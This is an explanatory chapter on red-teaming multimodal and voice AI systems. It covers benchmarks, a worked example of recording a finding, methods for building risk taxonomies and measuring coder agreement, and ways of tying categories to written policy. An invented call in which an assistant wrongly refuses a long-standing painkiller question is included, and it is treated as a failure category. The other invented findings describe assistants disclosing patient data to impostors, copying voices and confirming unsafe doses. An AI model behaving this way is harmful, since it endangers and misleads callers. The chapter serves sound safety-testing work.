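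Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made 9,725 short videos to study this kind of problem in content moderation (*Distributed Implicit Harm*). In 6,742, the meaning depends on the order of the scenes. In the other 2,983, it depends on picture and sound together, as it would if a narrator talked about garden pests over footage of migrants at a border. The set also includes benign videos on the same subjects that are hard to classify.

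A chain of AI models planned each harmful video, checked that its parts were harmless separately but harmful together, and wrote instructions for a video generator. Human reviewers then rejected 4.75% of the results. The researchers also showed a sample of the videos to 20 volunteers. Those who watched the harmful audio-visual clips in full judged them harmful 98% of the time. A separate group, who saw only the parts in shuffled order, did so 4% of the time.

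Of more than 30 models tested, the best caught fewer than 45% of the harmful videos. On videos that depend on the order of scenes, giving the models the study's list of harm categories raised detection from 18% to 44% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 21% to 38% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 11% to 15% for GPT-5.4. All three correctly classified at least 97% of the harmless videos, so a test using only harmless clips would have missed this weakness. The same weakness appeared with 178 harmful videos that the researchers collected from TikTok, YouTube and Instagram. This matters because the benchmark videos were written by an AI model to an unusual recipe, which might itself confuse other models. Training on the dataset raised some models' detection rates by over 60 percentage points, though the training and benchmark videos were made the same way.

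*MCBench* (Luong, Vu and colleagues, 2026) investigates why models fail at such combinations. It contains 1,196 scenarios in pairs, one safe and one unsafe, that differ in only one or two details. Each scenario has an image, a sound clip and a line of speech given as text. Gemini 2.5 Flash, now an old model, judged 64% of them correctly (guessing would give 50%). It caught 44% of the unsafe scenarios involving social harm, such as excluding someone because of their identity, and wrongly judged two-thirds of the safe scenarios in the crime category to be unsafe.

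The researchers then gave the model the deciding facts in words. It caught 99.8% of the unsafe scenarios, up from 70.7%, but its accuracy on the safe ones fell by 17 points. The model treated one worrying fact as decisive even when another made the situation harmless, so better sight and hearing alone would not have been enough. The list of facts may have encouraged this by leaving out everything irrelevant. A tester should still follow every unsafe combination with the most similar safe one, and count both missed dangers and false alarms.

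Changing one input while keeping the rest fixed works here too. *Video-SafetyBench* (2025) pairs each ten-second video with two questions, one openly harmful and one that sounds innocent but refers to what the video shows. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) turns 972 starting examples into 24 versions each, using different mixtures of text, pictures and sound, to test whether a model's safety depends on how the content is presented. An unrelated video is a useful control. In *Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding* (2025), the open model LLaVA-Video-72B scored 62.1 for safety on toxic prompts alone, 59.3 with an unrelated video and 45.3 with a relevant one, so most of the drop came from the video's content rather than the mere presence of a video.

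People also need to watch the results. Jiang and colleagues first had three AI models grade the generated videos, but all three agreed on only 62% of them, and human reviewers found that the models had missed harm that came from the combination of picture and sound. Three human experts then graded all 32,592 outputs, and all three agreed on 96%.

### Writing up a finding

Ahmad and colleagues concede that the usual record of input, output, category and severity will have to change as conversations get longer and use more kinds of input. Records from a voice campaign need several extra fields.

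The invented record below comes from the second round of the pharmacy's campaign. The tester, a pharmacist, plays a tired mother asking about syrup for a feverish child. The leaflet gives the dose as 5 ml.

| Field | Entry | Later question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original audio | Both sides of the call, on separate tracks, as the assistant received and sent them | What did each side actually say? |
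| Snapshot and settings | Model version 3.2, the chain's instructions of 4 May, Spanish voice B | Which version has the fault, and has a later one cured it? |
| Safeguards | Chain's filters on; none reacted. Same failure with filters off | Should the team repair the model's instructions, the filters or both? |
| Language and voice | Mexican Spanish; woman of about 40, tired, speaking live; loud kitchen fan | Which callers does this affect, and which has nobody tried? |
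| Turn history and timing | Third turn, 41 seconds in. Caller starts speaking 0.3 seconds before the assistant finishes its question | Did an earlier turn or the overlap contribute? |
| What happened | Caller asks if 15 ml ("quince") is right. Assistant says yes | Which kind of failure is this? |
| Expected behaviour | Say that 15 ml is too much and give the leaflet's dose | Which rule applies, and what would count as a pass? |
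| Repeats | Fan on: wrong in 4 calls out of 10. Fan off: wrong in none out of 10 | How often does it happen, and can someone else reproduce it? |
| Severity and reason | 3 out of 4. A child could get three times the right dose. Not 4, because the bottle also shows the dose | What should the team fix first? |

In the automatic transcript of this call, a mother asks about "cinco", or 5 ml, which is the right dose, and the assistant confirms it. The error can be detected only in the audio. A separate speech recogniser produced the transcript, and noise from the fan may have caused the recogniser, the assistant or both to mishear her.

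The team should save the sound and images that reached the assistant. A phone line may have removed part of what the tester's microphone picked up, and some moderation systems examine only a sample of the frames in a video. For video, the record should therefore include the original file, the frames that the system used and their timing against the sound.

A test's settings can include a second model. For example, GPT-Live can pass harder work to OpenAI's other models, and the result then reflects the safety training of the model that did the work. If the record names only the voice model, the finding could go to the wrong team.

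Testers should write down the expected behaviour before they make the call, because a plausible answer could sway them. People may honestly disagree about what that behaviour should be. For the child with the light bulb, one developer might want a refusal and another an answer that starts with "ask a grown-up to help". People may also disagree about the reason for the severity rating. The chief pharmacist might point out that a parent who has just heard "yes" from the pharmacy is unlikely to check the bottle, and raise the rating to 4.

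A hurried tester might have entered the same call as one line in a spreadsheet: "Spanish call, assistant confirmed wrong dose, severity high", with the transcript attached. The reviewer reads the transcript, checks the leaflet, finds that 5 ml is correct and closes the case as a false alarm. If the tester objects, an engineer may call the assistant from a quiet office and ask about 15 ml in Spanish. Because nobody noted the fan, the engineer tests without one, and the assistant answers correctly every time.

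## Sorting findings into risk categories

The wrong dose in the kitchen with the fan is one of several hundred records the pharmacy's team might have after two rounds, too many for the chief pharmacist to deal with one at a time. Grouping the records shows which failures recur and lets the team assign, repair and test related failures together. A ready-made list of risks would save time, but it would have no category for a failure its writers hadn't imagined.

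The alternative is to build the categories from the findings. Social scientists do much the same with interview transcripts. They call attaching labels "coding" and the person who does it a "coder."

### From findings to categories

A coder listens to the recording of each finding and gives it a short label for what the assistant did wrong. The label should describe what happens in the recording, such as "confirmed a wrong dose" rather than "safety problem", which would fit almost any finding. The next step is to group labels that describe the same kind of failure. The table shows this for eight invented findings from the pharmacy's campaign.

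| What happened | Label | First grouping |
|---|---|---|
| A tester imitates a patient's voice and gives her date of birth. The assistant lists her medicines | Told an impostor a patient's medicines | Disclosure |
| A tester says he is collecting his neighbour's order. The assistant mentions her antidepressants | Named a patient's medicine to a neighbour | Disclosure |
| The line breaks up, and the assistant finishes its sentence in the caller's voice | Switched to the caller's voice | Unauthorised voice |
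| A tester plays a clip of his mother and asks for a reminder in her voice. The assistant obliges | Copied a voice on request | Unauthorised voice |
| A tester plays a pharmacist's voicemail and asks if he sounds intelligent. The assistant says "not especially" | Judged intelligence from a voice | Guess about a speaker |
| Another tester plays the voicemail and asks about the accent. The assistant says the man is from Glasgow, as if it knew | Stated origin as a fact | Guess about a speaker |
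| With a fan running, the assistant confirms 15 ml of a child's syrup. The leaflet gives 5 ml | Confirmed a wrong dose | Unsafe dose |
| A recording of a child asks how many headache tablets to take. The assistant gives the adult dose | Gave a child the adult dose | Unsafe dose |

Somebody copies a voice in the calls with the imitated patient, the broken line and the mother's voice, but grouping them all as "impersonation" would combine two problems that need different fixes. When the tester imitates the patient, the assistant wrongly accepts him as the patient, which calls for a better identity check. On the other two calls the assistant itself copies a voice, and the fix is to train it differently or filter its voice.

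Each group then needs a name, a definition and rules about what belongs in it. "Unauthorised voice", for example, could be defined as the assistant speaking in any voice except the one the chain has chosen. The category includes both accidental and requested changes of voice, even if they last only one word. It excludes changes of pace or mood in the chosen voice. It also excludes callers who imitate other people. The rule should put those calls under "disclosure" if the assistant reveals anything, because coders have to guess where a finding belongs when an exclusion doesn't name another category.

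### When one category should become two

The two voicemail findings seem to belong together because in both the assistant drew a conclusion about a man from his voice. OpenAI's work on GPT-4o sorted such conclusions into two categories. An "ungrounded inference" is a conclusion about a speaker that nobody could reach from the audio alone, such as one about their intelligence, occupation, religious belief, personality, eye colour or criminal history. A "sensitive trait attribution" is a conclusion that the audio could plausibly support, such as one about the speaker's accent or nationality.

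The categories have to be separate because they require different replies. GPT-4o should refuse to judge a speaker's intelligence but give a hedged answer about an accent, such as that the speaker sounds British "based on the audio". If OpenAI had used a single category, a rule requiring refusal would have made a careful answer about an accent count as a failure, while a rule allowing hedged answers would have let "he sounds fairly clever, as far as I can tell" pass.

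The pharmacy's team can apply the same test to its other groups by writing the ideal reply to each finding. On both disclosure calls, the assistant should say nothing about the medicines until it knows who is calling. The unsafe-dose findings need different replies. The tired mother needs the right number, but the child needs an adult or a pharmacist, and even an accurate dose would be the wrong reply. The team should therefore split that group into "wrong dose" and "missed child". Conversely, two categories that always call for the same reply and the same repair are probably one.

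The boundary between OpenAI's two categories isn't entirely clear. A man can grow up in Glasgow and hold a Canadian passport, so audio is better evidence of accent than of nationality. The examples also leave out age, which matters a great deal to the pharmacy chain. It wants its assistant to ask for an adult when a caller sounds like a child, without saying how old the caller sounds. A developer who borrowed the two categories would have to write that rule separately.

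### Causes, techniques and harms

"Impersonation" was a poor category because it is a technique, while the other categories on the list are failures. Lists of risks often mix techniques and failures with causes and victims.

Suppose the team had used five headings: impersonation, background noise, children, privacy and wrong doses. The call with the fan fits three of them. One coder could file it under noise and another under wrong doses, and both would be right. Giving each call only one heading undercounts wrong doses, but giving it every heading that fits makes the totals add up to more calls than the testers made.

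The areas that GPT-4o's testers covered were mixed in this way. OpenAI's list includes bias, copyright, "fraudulent behavior and impersonation", "natural science capabilities" and "multilingual observations". The list is a reasonable plan for exploring a new model, since it does no harm if two testers find the same failure while testing different areas. It would work badly as a set of labels, because a fraud in Portuguese would belong in at least two categories.

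The remedy is to give each finding one category, for what the assistant did, and to record everything else in separate fields.

| Call | Failure (the category) | Likely cause | Technique | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen fan | Wrong dose | Background noise | None | A child takes too much syrup |
| Imitated patient | Disclosure | Weak identity check | Impersonation | A former partner learns about her health |
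| Broken line | Unauthorised voice | Damaged audio | None | The caller is frightened and stops trusting the service |

Anyone who wants all the failures linked to noise can still find them by searching the cause column. Keeping the cause out of the category also saves the team from moving findings every time the diagnosis changes, since the cause is usually a guess until an engineer has looked into it.

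### Measuring agreement between coders

Definitions that seem clear to the person who wrote them may not be clear to anyone else. To check, two coders label the same findings independently and compare the results.

Suppose the team had kept "impersonation" as a category, and two coders had sorted the same 200 findings by whether they belonged in it. Coder A included 60 and coder B included 50.

| | B: impersonation | B: something else | Total |
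|---|---|---|---|
| A: impersonation | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| A: something else | 10 | 130 | 140 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

They agreed on 170 findings, or 85%, but they would have agreed on many of them by chance. If A says yes 30% of the time and B 25% of the time, with no connection between their choices, they will both say yes to 7.5% of the findings (0.30 × 0.25) and both say no to 52.5% (0.70 × 0.75), which adds up to 60% agreement.

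Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this. If *p*<sub>o</sub> is the agreement the coders reached and *p*<sub>e</sub> the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>) = (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625.

The coders' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.625, where 0 means they did no better than chance and 1 means they agreed every time.

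The correction matters most for rare categories, which in safety work are often the serious ones. Suppose each coder marks 10 of the 200 findings as involving a missed child, and both mark 4 of the same findings. They agree on 94% of the findings, because nearly all the calls obviously involve adults, but kappa is only 0.37. The team should calculate kappa for each category separately, because a single figure for the whole list could hide a category that nobody can apply reliably.

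No value of kappa is a natural pass mark, and the disagreements are more useful than the score. Suppose that in 15 of the 20 findings that only A labeled impersonation, the assistant slipped into the caller's voice, and the definition doesn't say whether that counts. A rule excluding such cases would raise agreement to 185 of the 200 findings and kappa to about 0.79. The team would need new findings to test the rule, because the coders have already discussed these.

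Coders can also agree and both be wrong. If they work from the faulty transcript of the fan call, they will both mark the finding as a false alarm. Coders from the same office, with the same first language and training, may share blind spots that no agreement statistic can detect.

### Trying the categories on new findings, and stopping

The coders then test the categories on the next batch of findings, applying them as written and noting every case in which they have to change something. If a finding fits no category, they should put it in an "unsorted" pile, because forcing it into the nearest category hides the fact that the categories don't cover it.

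A finding may require the team to change a definition or add a category, as in two invented calls from the pharmacy's third round. In the first, a patient calls from work on speakerphone, with colleagues talking nearby, and the assistant reads out her medicines. The team had defined disclosure as telling someone other than the patient, which doesn't cover colleagues overhearing, so the team changes "telling" to "letting someone learn". In the second, a caller asks about a strong painkiller he has taken for years, and the assistant hangs up. The team has no category for wrongful refusal, so it adds one.

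On the third call, the assistant speaks Spanish with a marked English accent. OpenAI's testers found that GPT-4o also sometimes used a non-native accent in languages other than English, and the company noted that this might raise concerns about bias. The pharmacy's assistant is using its approved voice, so the finding doesn't belong under "unauthorised voice". The team has to decide whether the accent is a risk or just poor quality, which coding more findings won't settle.

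At some point the changes should become rare. *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems* (Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann, 2013) is a standard guide for researchers who build classifications. Its method can start from data or from existing ideas. Its objective ending conditions determine when to stop, and its subjective ones concern the quality of the result. Stating these conditions beforehand makes it harder to stop just because the deadline has arrived. In practice, many researchers are vague about them. *An Update for Taxonomy Designers* (Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues, 2021) analysed 164 articles on taxonomies and concluded that the use of the 2013 method lacked consistency and transparency.

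The pharmacy could write its own stopping conditions on half a page. For instance, the team might stop when two consecutive batches of 50 findings have produced no new, split or merged categories and no changed definitions. It could add a judgement about quality, such as whether a new coder can apply the list after an hour's reading.

The rule means little unless the batches differ from one another. A hundred more findings from the same eight testers in the same quiet office would probably leave the list unchanged, even if it lacked important categories. With varied batches, the rule still shows only that the categories have settled for the kinds of call the team has tried. It does not estimate how many kinds remain undiscovered, and the team should reopen the list when the model, the language or the service changes.

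### Starting from reported harm

A bottom-up taxonomy can also draw on sources other than red-team findings. In *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)*, Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues (2026) built theirs from harms that people reported or feared from synthetic voices. They searched four collections of incidents, including the AI Incident Database and the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, for terms such as "voice" and "deepfake". They read the 734 results and kept 569. They then added 2,221 Reddit posts and comments, and 1,067 reports from 187 people in the United States. Some of these reports described incidents that the person only suspected.

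Two researchers separately coded a fifth of each dataset, line by line, then compared their labels and settled the differences. Their agreement on this part, measured by kappa, was 0.81. They divided the rest between them, so only one of them coded each remaining item, and met weekly. The resulting taxonomy has six broad types of risk, divided into 22 narrower types and 82 specific ones. The broad types range from privacy and cybersecurity to labour rights and psychological harm. Sharma and colleagues don't report a rule for when to stop adding categories.

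Testers can't discover some of the reported harms just by talking to the finished product, because those harms come from how a company obtained or used a recording. Voice actors described long auditions with vague instructions, which they believed were a way to harvest voice samples. One said that a games company had cloned her voice to redo faulty lines, when it would normally have hired her again.

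The taxonomy also has gaps, because a search for cloned and synthetic voices won't find an assistant that confirms the wrong dose in its own approved voice. The result also depended on who sent in reports, since 96 of the 187 people were voice actors, and the risks to labour and commercial rights appeared only among voice actors and celebrities. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the taxonomy doesn't measure how severe or common the risks are, or what causes them, and that it may miss future attacks.

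Several of the 22 narrower types overlap. Sexual material made with someone's cloned voice could go under privacy or psychological harm, and impersonation appears in several entries, including those on espionage, elections and harassment. Because Sharma and colleagues let one item carry several risks, the overlap matters little in a survey of what can go wrong, but a testing team that wants to count failures would have to redefine the types. The team could use a separate part of the paper that describes six "pathways" to harm, such as companies collecting recordings for one purpose and then training a model on them. Keeping the pathways separate from the harms follows the same principle as the pharmacy's extra columns.

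### Starting from theory

*Towards Probing Speech-Specific Risks in Large Multimodal Models* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) starts from definitions rather than incidents. It defines eight categories of risk in speech that looks harmless in a transcript but is hurtful because of its delivery or the speakers' identity. Two are forms of hostility, malicious sarcasm and threats. Three cover mocking imitation of people's gender, age or ethnicity, and three cover replies that reflect stereotypes about the same traits.

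To test whether models could recognise these risks, they kept the words the same and changed the voices. A reply might count as a stereotype when the speaker it answers is elderly, but not when the speaker is young. They made 1,800 clips this way, half of them risky. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a leading model at the time, did barely better than guessing. GPT-4, which received the words and a written description of the speakers, judged the three kinds of stereotype correctly 92% to 98% of the time. This suggests the definitions are clear enough to apply, although GPT-4 had also helped write the examples.

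Yang and colleagues started from theory, so they could name risks for which they had no recordings. They tested only four of their eight categories because the limits and safeguards of their text-to-speech systems prevented them from producing threats or any of the mocking imitations. They tested "ethnicity" only with an Indian accent, because the system they used offered no other suitable one. The list of categories alone does not show how uneven the evidence is.

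The pharmacy's findings would hardly fit this taxonomy, which covers what people say to each other rather than what an assistant does. The category names can also be misleading. "Malicious imitation" here means mockery, while impersonation in the taxonomy by Sharma and colleagues is mostly fraud and false attribution. A team that merged the two lists by matching similar names would put a cruel joke about someone's accent in the same category as a forged call from a bank.

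### Starting from someone else's dataset

Many test developers don't sort findings, because they reuse a dataset that already has categories. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who create or reuse datasets for red-teaming text models. Twenty thought of red teaming as exploring an enormous space of possible prompts to find ones that make the model fail. The other two treated it as detecting content that fits a known definition of harm.

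A search still needs a way to recognise success, and testers often use other people's categories for this. Ten of the 22 reused existing datasets and generally adopted the definitions of harm along with the prompts. Others filtered their material with a safety classifier, and so adopted its definitions and thresholds. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that the people they interviewed rarely challenged such definitions after adopting them. Some did, including one who removed 100 prompts about copyright from a well-known benchmark because he disagreed with its labels.

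Researchers have a sensible reason to reuse existing datasets, since they can compare their results only if they test the same things. But reuse can make a dataset look more varied than it is. One participant said that a collection of more than 100 supposedly harmful actions mostly repeated the same actions in different words. Researchers who build a dataset from scratch still have to choose what to include. A participant collecting examples of social stigma kept only those that seemed reasonable to his team and to people living in the United States.

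Of two participants who worked from real conversations between people and models, one fixed 22 categories before the sessions began, and the other read the conversations and grouped them into six. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues conclude that fixed categories keep the work tied to its aims but may miss unexpected harms, while categories drawn from the data can catch those harms but depend more on the judgement of the person grouping them. The pharmacy could combine the two approaches by fixing a few categories it already knows it needs, such as wrong doses, and choosing the rest once the calls come in.

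These interviews are weak evidence about large companies, because fifteen of the participants were doctoral students and only three worked in industry. The study also left out multimodal work. Its account of where categories come from is still plausible for voice, where few datasets exist and the temptation to reuse one is strong.

None of the 22 had worked on red teaming with experts from outside computer science, and some had run into questions that such experts might have answered. One researcher working abroad couldn't decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law where he worked differed from the law in his home country.

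## Tying risk categories to written policy

The researcher who couldn't decide about cannabis had a category but no rule for what the system may say. A category only identifies a subject, such as drugs. Without a written rule, two graders can hear the same reply, agree on its subject and still disagree on whether it is a failure.

### What a rule adds to a category

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety benchmark for chatbots from MLCommons, a non-profit association of companies and academics. The benchmark has 12 hazard categories and describes acceptable and unacceptable replies for each. Under "sexual content", for example, a reply may describe sex acts in clinical terms but may not contain pornography or erotic chat. Graders must judge only by the written policy, not their own opinions. They usually mark a truly ambiguous reply as benign, and flag it for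 further review if they can't decide.

The same answer can pass under one rule and fail under another. In AILuminate, medical advice passes if it comes with a disclaimer, and graders don't check whether the advice is correct. If the pharmacy used this rule, an assistant that told the tired mother "15 ml, but check with your doctor" would pass, and one that gave the correct 5 ml without a warning would fail. Graders with no medical training can apply the rule to any chatbot, which helps when comparing many of them, but the rule would be dangerous in a pharmacy.

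Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) keep categories and rules on separate levels in *Poly-Guard*, a dataset for testing text filters. Under "child sexual exploitation" on social media, one of their rules forbids posting, requesting, sharing or linking to abuse material, including fictional and AI-generated depictions. A grader with only the category name might have let a fictional depiction through. Kang, Chen and colleagues also note that a category such as privacy can mean very different things on a social network and in a personnel department.

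A grader should also be able to explain how the rule applies. *ConsisGuard* (2026), a paper on safety filters, calls an explanation policy-grounded if it identifies the risk, cites or paraphrases the rule, and connects the rule to the input. An explanation that is generic or relies on an irrelevant rule is weakly grounded. Testers can use the same standard when they write up findings. A grounded entry about the man who collected his neighbour's order might read: "The assistant named a patient's antidepressants. Rule 4 forbids naming medicines to anyone who hasn't passed the identity check. The caller said he was her neighbour and didn't take the check."

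### What a finding can show about a rule

The assistant broke rule 4 on the neighbour's call, so the team needs to fix the assistant. But the tester who imitated a patient gave her date of birth. If the identity check asks for nothing else, the assistant followed the rule exactly and still told an impostor which medicines she takes. Training it to follow the rule more strictly wouldn't help, so the chain has to change the rule to also ask for something a former partner is unlikely to know.

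A third call could show that two rules conflict. Suppose rule 9 requires the assistant to give callers whatever information they need in an emergency. A father rings because his adult daughter has swallowed tablets from an unlabelled box and is barely conscious. The ambulance crew wants to know what the pharmacy gave her. He can't pass the identity check, so the assistant has to break either rule 4 or rule 9. The chain must decide which rule takes priority. It might put emergencies first and have a pharmacist take over the call.

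A tester could reasonably file all three calls under "disclosure". If the tester doesn't also record how each call relates to the rules, an engineer may try to fix all of them by retraining the assistant, which would help only with the call involving the neighbour.

### Extracting rules from audio platforms

In *AudioGuard* (April 2026), Kang and colleagues set out to base a whole taxonomy of audio risks on written policy. They collected the public safety policies of more than 20 platforms for podcasts, meetings, messaging, voice chat and live streaming, including Spotify, Zoom, WhatsApp, Discord and Twitch. They used a language model to help extract the enforceable rules and arrange them in a single hierarchy.

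They describe this step only briefly, but they prepared their filter's training text using the method from *Poly-Guard*, which explains extraction in more detail. There, a software agent found policy pages, started from each document's table of contents and followed the links to further sections. GPT-4o then picked out candidate rules, refined them and grouped them into categories. More than 150 policy documents yielded over 1,000 rules in more than 400 categories.

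*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* sorts the risks found in eight government policies and 16 company policies into 314 detailed categories. The researchers chose to read the policies line by line instead of using a language model, which can process far more documents than a person has time to read but may invent a rule or drop half of one. Close reading brings out small differences between policies. For example, OpenAI's policy prohibited tailored legal, medical or financial advice without professional review, while Google's policy for its Gemma models also mentioned accounting and government services.

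Merging rules can lose information even if every extraction is correct. Suppose a podcast platform forbids imitating a real person's voice to mislead listeners, "except in obvious parody", and a messaging app forbids all impersonation. If both rules share an "impersonation" category, the merged rule must either ban parody on podcasts or permit it in private messages, where a hoax is harder to recognise. A team can undo the merger if it keeps the original sentence, its source and its date next to each extracted rule. Someone should also compare a sample of the extracted rules with the originals, paying particular attention to words such as "unless" and "except".

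The labels that Kang and colleagues ended up with fall into three groups.

| Group | Labels | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Criminal, drugs, fraud, harassment, hate, illegal, misinformation, privacy, self-harm, sexual, terrorism, unauthorized advice, violence, weapons, and a category for other risks | Transcript |
| Speaker | Child; more than 6,000 named public figures | Sound |
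| Events | Gunfire or explosions, distress, sexual sounds, breaking or forced entry, violence or struggle, crashes | Sound |

Most of the public figures come from VoxCeleb2, a research collection of celebrities' speech, and the researchers added missing ones by hand. The paper lists the 15 content categories without defining them or giving the platform rules behind them. A call selling stolen bank cards could plausibly be "fraud", "criminal" or "illegal", but the text filter assigns only one label to each transcript. Another team using the list would have to define the boundaries between categories itself.

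### From scores to a decision

AudioGuard contains two detectors. One listens to the recording and gives each speaker and event label a score between 0 and 1. The other transcribes the speech and scores the content categories from the text. Each policy rule then combines some of these scores. If *s*<sub>k</sub> is the score for sound label *k*, *c*<sub>l</sub> the score for content category *l*, and τ the threshold that a score must reach, then rule *r* has the form

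φ<sub>r</sub>(*s*, *c*) = (*s*<sub>k</sub> ≥ τ<sub>k</sub> for every *k* in *S*<sub>r</sub>) ∧ (*c*<sub>l</sub> ≥ τ<sub>l</sub> for every *l* in *C*<sub>r</sub>).

*S*<sub>r</sub> and *C*<sub>r</sub> are the sound labels and content categories that the rule lists, and ∧ means "and". The rule fires only when every listed score reaches its threshold. A list of rules in order of priority then determines whether the system allows the audio, blocks it or sends it for review.

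For example, one rule might block sexual content in a child's voice when the child and sexual scores are both at least 0.5. A second rule, lower on the list, sends audio for review if the child score is at least 0.3 and the sexual score is at least 0.5. The system allows anything that triggers neither rule. The scores below are invented.

| Recording | Child score | Sexual score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
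| Child's voice, sexual words | 0.82 | 0.91 | Block |
| Adult's voice, same words | 0.08 | 0.91 | Allow |
| Child's voice, bus timetable | 0.82 | 0.02 | Allow |
| Child's voice on a bad line, sexual words | 0.41 | 0.91 | Review |

The last recording shows a weakness of this kind of rule. A high score on one condition can't make up for a low score on another. Without the second rule, the system would allow the recording even with a sexual score of 0.99. The thresholds therefore affect the outcome as much as the wording of the rule does. On the researchers' own benchmark, average accuracy was 87% with all thresholds at 0.5, but only 36% at 0.1 and 40% at 0.9.

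Rules that combine two content categories are harder to enforce. Kang and colleagues trained the text filter to choose a single label for each transcript, and the scores from this kind of classifier normally add up to 1. If so, two categories can't both score above 0.5, and a rule against fraud combined with harassment would almost never be triggered at that threshold. A rule that combines a voice with a content category avoids this problem because the two scores come from separate detectors.

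The rules also can't depend on facts that neither detector measures, such as whether a speaker agreed to have their voice cloned. An exception for parody would need a parody label, which the system doesn't have.

### The same recording in two deployments

The right decision about a recording also depends on where it is used. Kang and colleagues therefore write separate rules for each type of deployment, such as voice chat or voice cloning.

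Suppose a 13-year-old girl asks how the contraceptive pill works, and the recording scores 0.82 for a child's voice and 0.64 for sexual content. If she is calling a school health service, its assistant should answer her or fetch a nurse, so the service puts a rule allowing this combination at the top of its list. If someone uploads the same recording to a voice-cloning service as a sample, that service should block it under a rule that applies to any child's voice, whatever is said. Both services can use the same detectors without retraining them, which Kang and colleagues present as an advantage of their design. Ghosh and colleagues similarly let AILuminate users leave out the sexual content or specialised advice category where it doesn't suit the application.

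But a rule can't distinguish between content that gets the same label. The health service's rule would also allow a call in which an adult pressures a child to talk about sex, because the "sexual" label covers both the medical question and the abuse. Changing the thresholds wouldn't reliably separate the two. AILuminate has separate categories for sexual content, sex-related crimes and child sexual exploitation, but adding such a distinction to AudioGuard would mean retraining the text filter or adding another detector.

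*SingGuard* (2026), a filter for text and images, is more flexible. Its default policy covers more than 80 detailed types of risk, but an operator can narrow, expand or add rules while the filter is in use. The model has to base each decision on the current rules. An operator could write "a child may ask about her own health" without needing a label for it. But the result then depends on how the model interprets the sentence, which is harder to check than a number.

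### Whether the rules or the red teaming came first

Kang and colleagues give two accounts of how they developed their taxonomy. In the abstract and introduction, they say they red-teamed audio systems, found weaknesses and developed the taxonomy from that work. In the method section, they say they first built the taxonomy from the platforms' policies, then did red teaming "guided by the taxonomy" to create test recordings. Both accounts could be true if an early round of probing influenced the taxonomy and a later round used it, but the method section describes only the later round.

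The order affects what happens to a harmful recording that breaks no rule. The researchers kept an unsafe recording only if human reviewers checked it against the taxonomy and found a clear policy violation. This is sensible for a clean benchmark, but it would have removed any recording that exposed a gap in the taxonomy. In the final check, they also discarded every example on which their three annotators disagreed, which are the examples most likely to show where a rule is unclear.

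Platform policies are also a limited starting point because Spotify and Discord write their rules mainly for people who upload recordings or talk to each other, whereas a red team for a voice assistant tests what the assistant does. OpenAI's testers found that GPT-4o could unintentionally imitate the user's voice. A taxonomy that lists 6,000 public figures has no label for this when the user is a private person. It also has no label for guessing a speaker's intelligence from their voice, which OpenAI made a separate risk category.

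Starting from policy can still help testers find situations they would rarely come across. For GPT-Live, OpenAI generated some test prompts from its safety policies and related guidance, targeting difficult cases and the boundaries of the rules, then converted the text into speech. The company says this let it cover situations that are rare or hard to sample.

Starting from findings can reveal the unexpected voice imitation, but it misses whatever the testers never try. If none of them attempts fraud, the taxonomy will have no category for fraud, even where the law requires the developer to prevent it. Categories based only on findings also carry little authority. A tester may label a reply "creepy", but an engineer can't tell from that label whether the company has to fix it.

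The pharmacy can combine the two approaches. Before the first round, the chief pharmacist and a lawyer write two pages of rules based on privacy law, professional standards and the model developer's terms of use. Testers spend part of their time trying to make the system break these rules and part of it exploring freely. After the round, the team checks each finding against the rules. Anything harmful that breaks no rule goes to the chief pharmacist, who has a week to write a new rule or record why she did not. The team then gives testers the updated rules for the next round and regrades the old recordings, because a call that passed under May's rules may fail under June's.

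This procedure can settle the case of the assistant that spoke Spanish with a marked English accent, which the coders couldn't decide. The chief pharmacist might conclude that an accent breaks no rule, but that Spanish-speaking callers must understand a dose as well as English-speaking callers do. Testers can check this by asking callers in both languages to repeat the dose they heard.

### Whose rules to use

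Companies write policies partly to avoid lawsuits and protect their business, and a taxonomy based on those policies may inherit the same priorities. *AIR 2024* offers some evidence of this. None of the company policies it examined covered harm to workers, such as excessive surveillance or worse jobs, although President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025, did. Only Stability AI, known for its image generators, specifically addressed non-consensual nudity. The voice actors who told Sharma and colleagues about suspicious auditions have similar reason to distrust company rules, since a company that profits from collecting voices has little incentive to forbid it.

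One remedy is to use sources with different interests. *Poly-Guard* combines company rules with material from regulators, bar associations and technical standards bodies. But governments have their own interests too. Chinese regulators push companies to adopt some categories, such as "subverting state power", that *AIR 2024* describes as censorship. Relying on governments alone would also have produced a shorter list, because the company policies covered more kinds of risk than the regulations did.

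If the team records the source of each rule, a developer can ban fraud without also banning political dissent, where the law allows. Dropping written policies wouldn't remove the influence of commercial interests, because the developer's staff would still decide what counts as harm. Outsiders would also have no document to criticise.

*AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), a benchmark based on government regulations and company policies, found that China's rules covered violations of likeness rights, while the EU and US regulations it examined did not. This difference matters for cloned faces and arguably for cloned voices. The rules in all three places covered privacy violations, discrimination, misrepresentation and advice in heavily regulated industries, so a developer could use a common set of rules and add local ones.

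Adapting tests to another country takes more than translation. Kang and colleagues machine-translated 1,350 examples into each of 16 other languages while keeping the intended risk the same. Their results can show whether a filter still works in Hindi, but not whether the rule suits listeners in India. AILuminate's first version had a similar limitation. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that its guidelines followed American cultural norms and had no public comment period. MLCommons' *Expanding AILuminate* describes research that adapts the hazard categories for each region, with native speakers checking that the prompts reflect local concerns. The researcher with the cannabis prompts could grade them under each country's law and publish both results.

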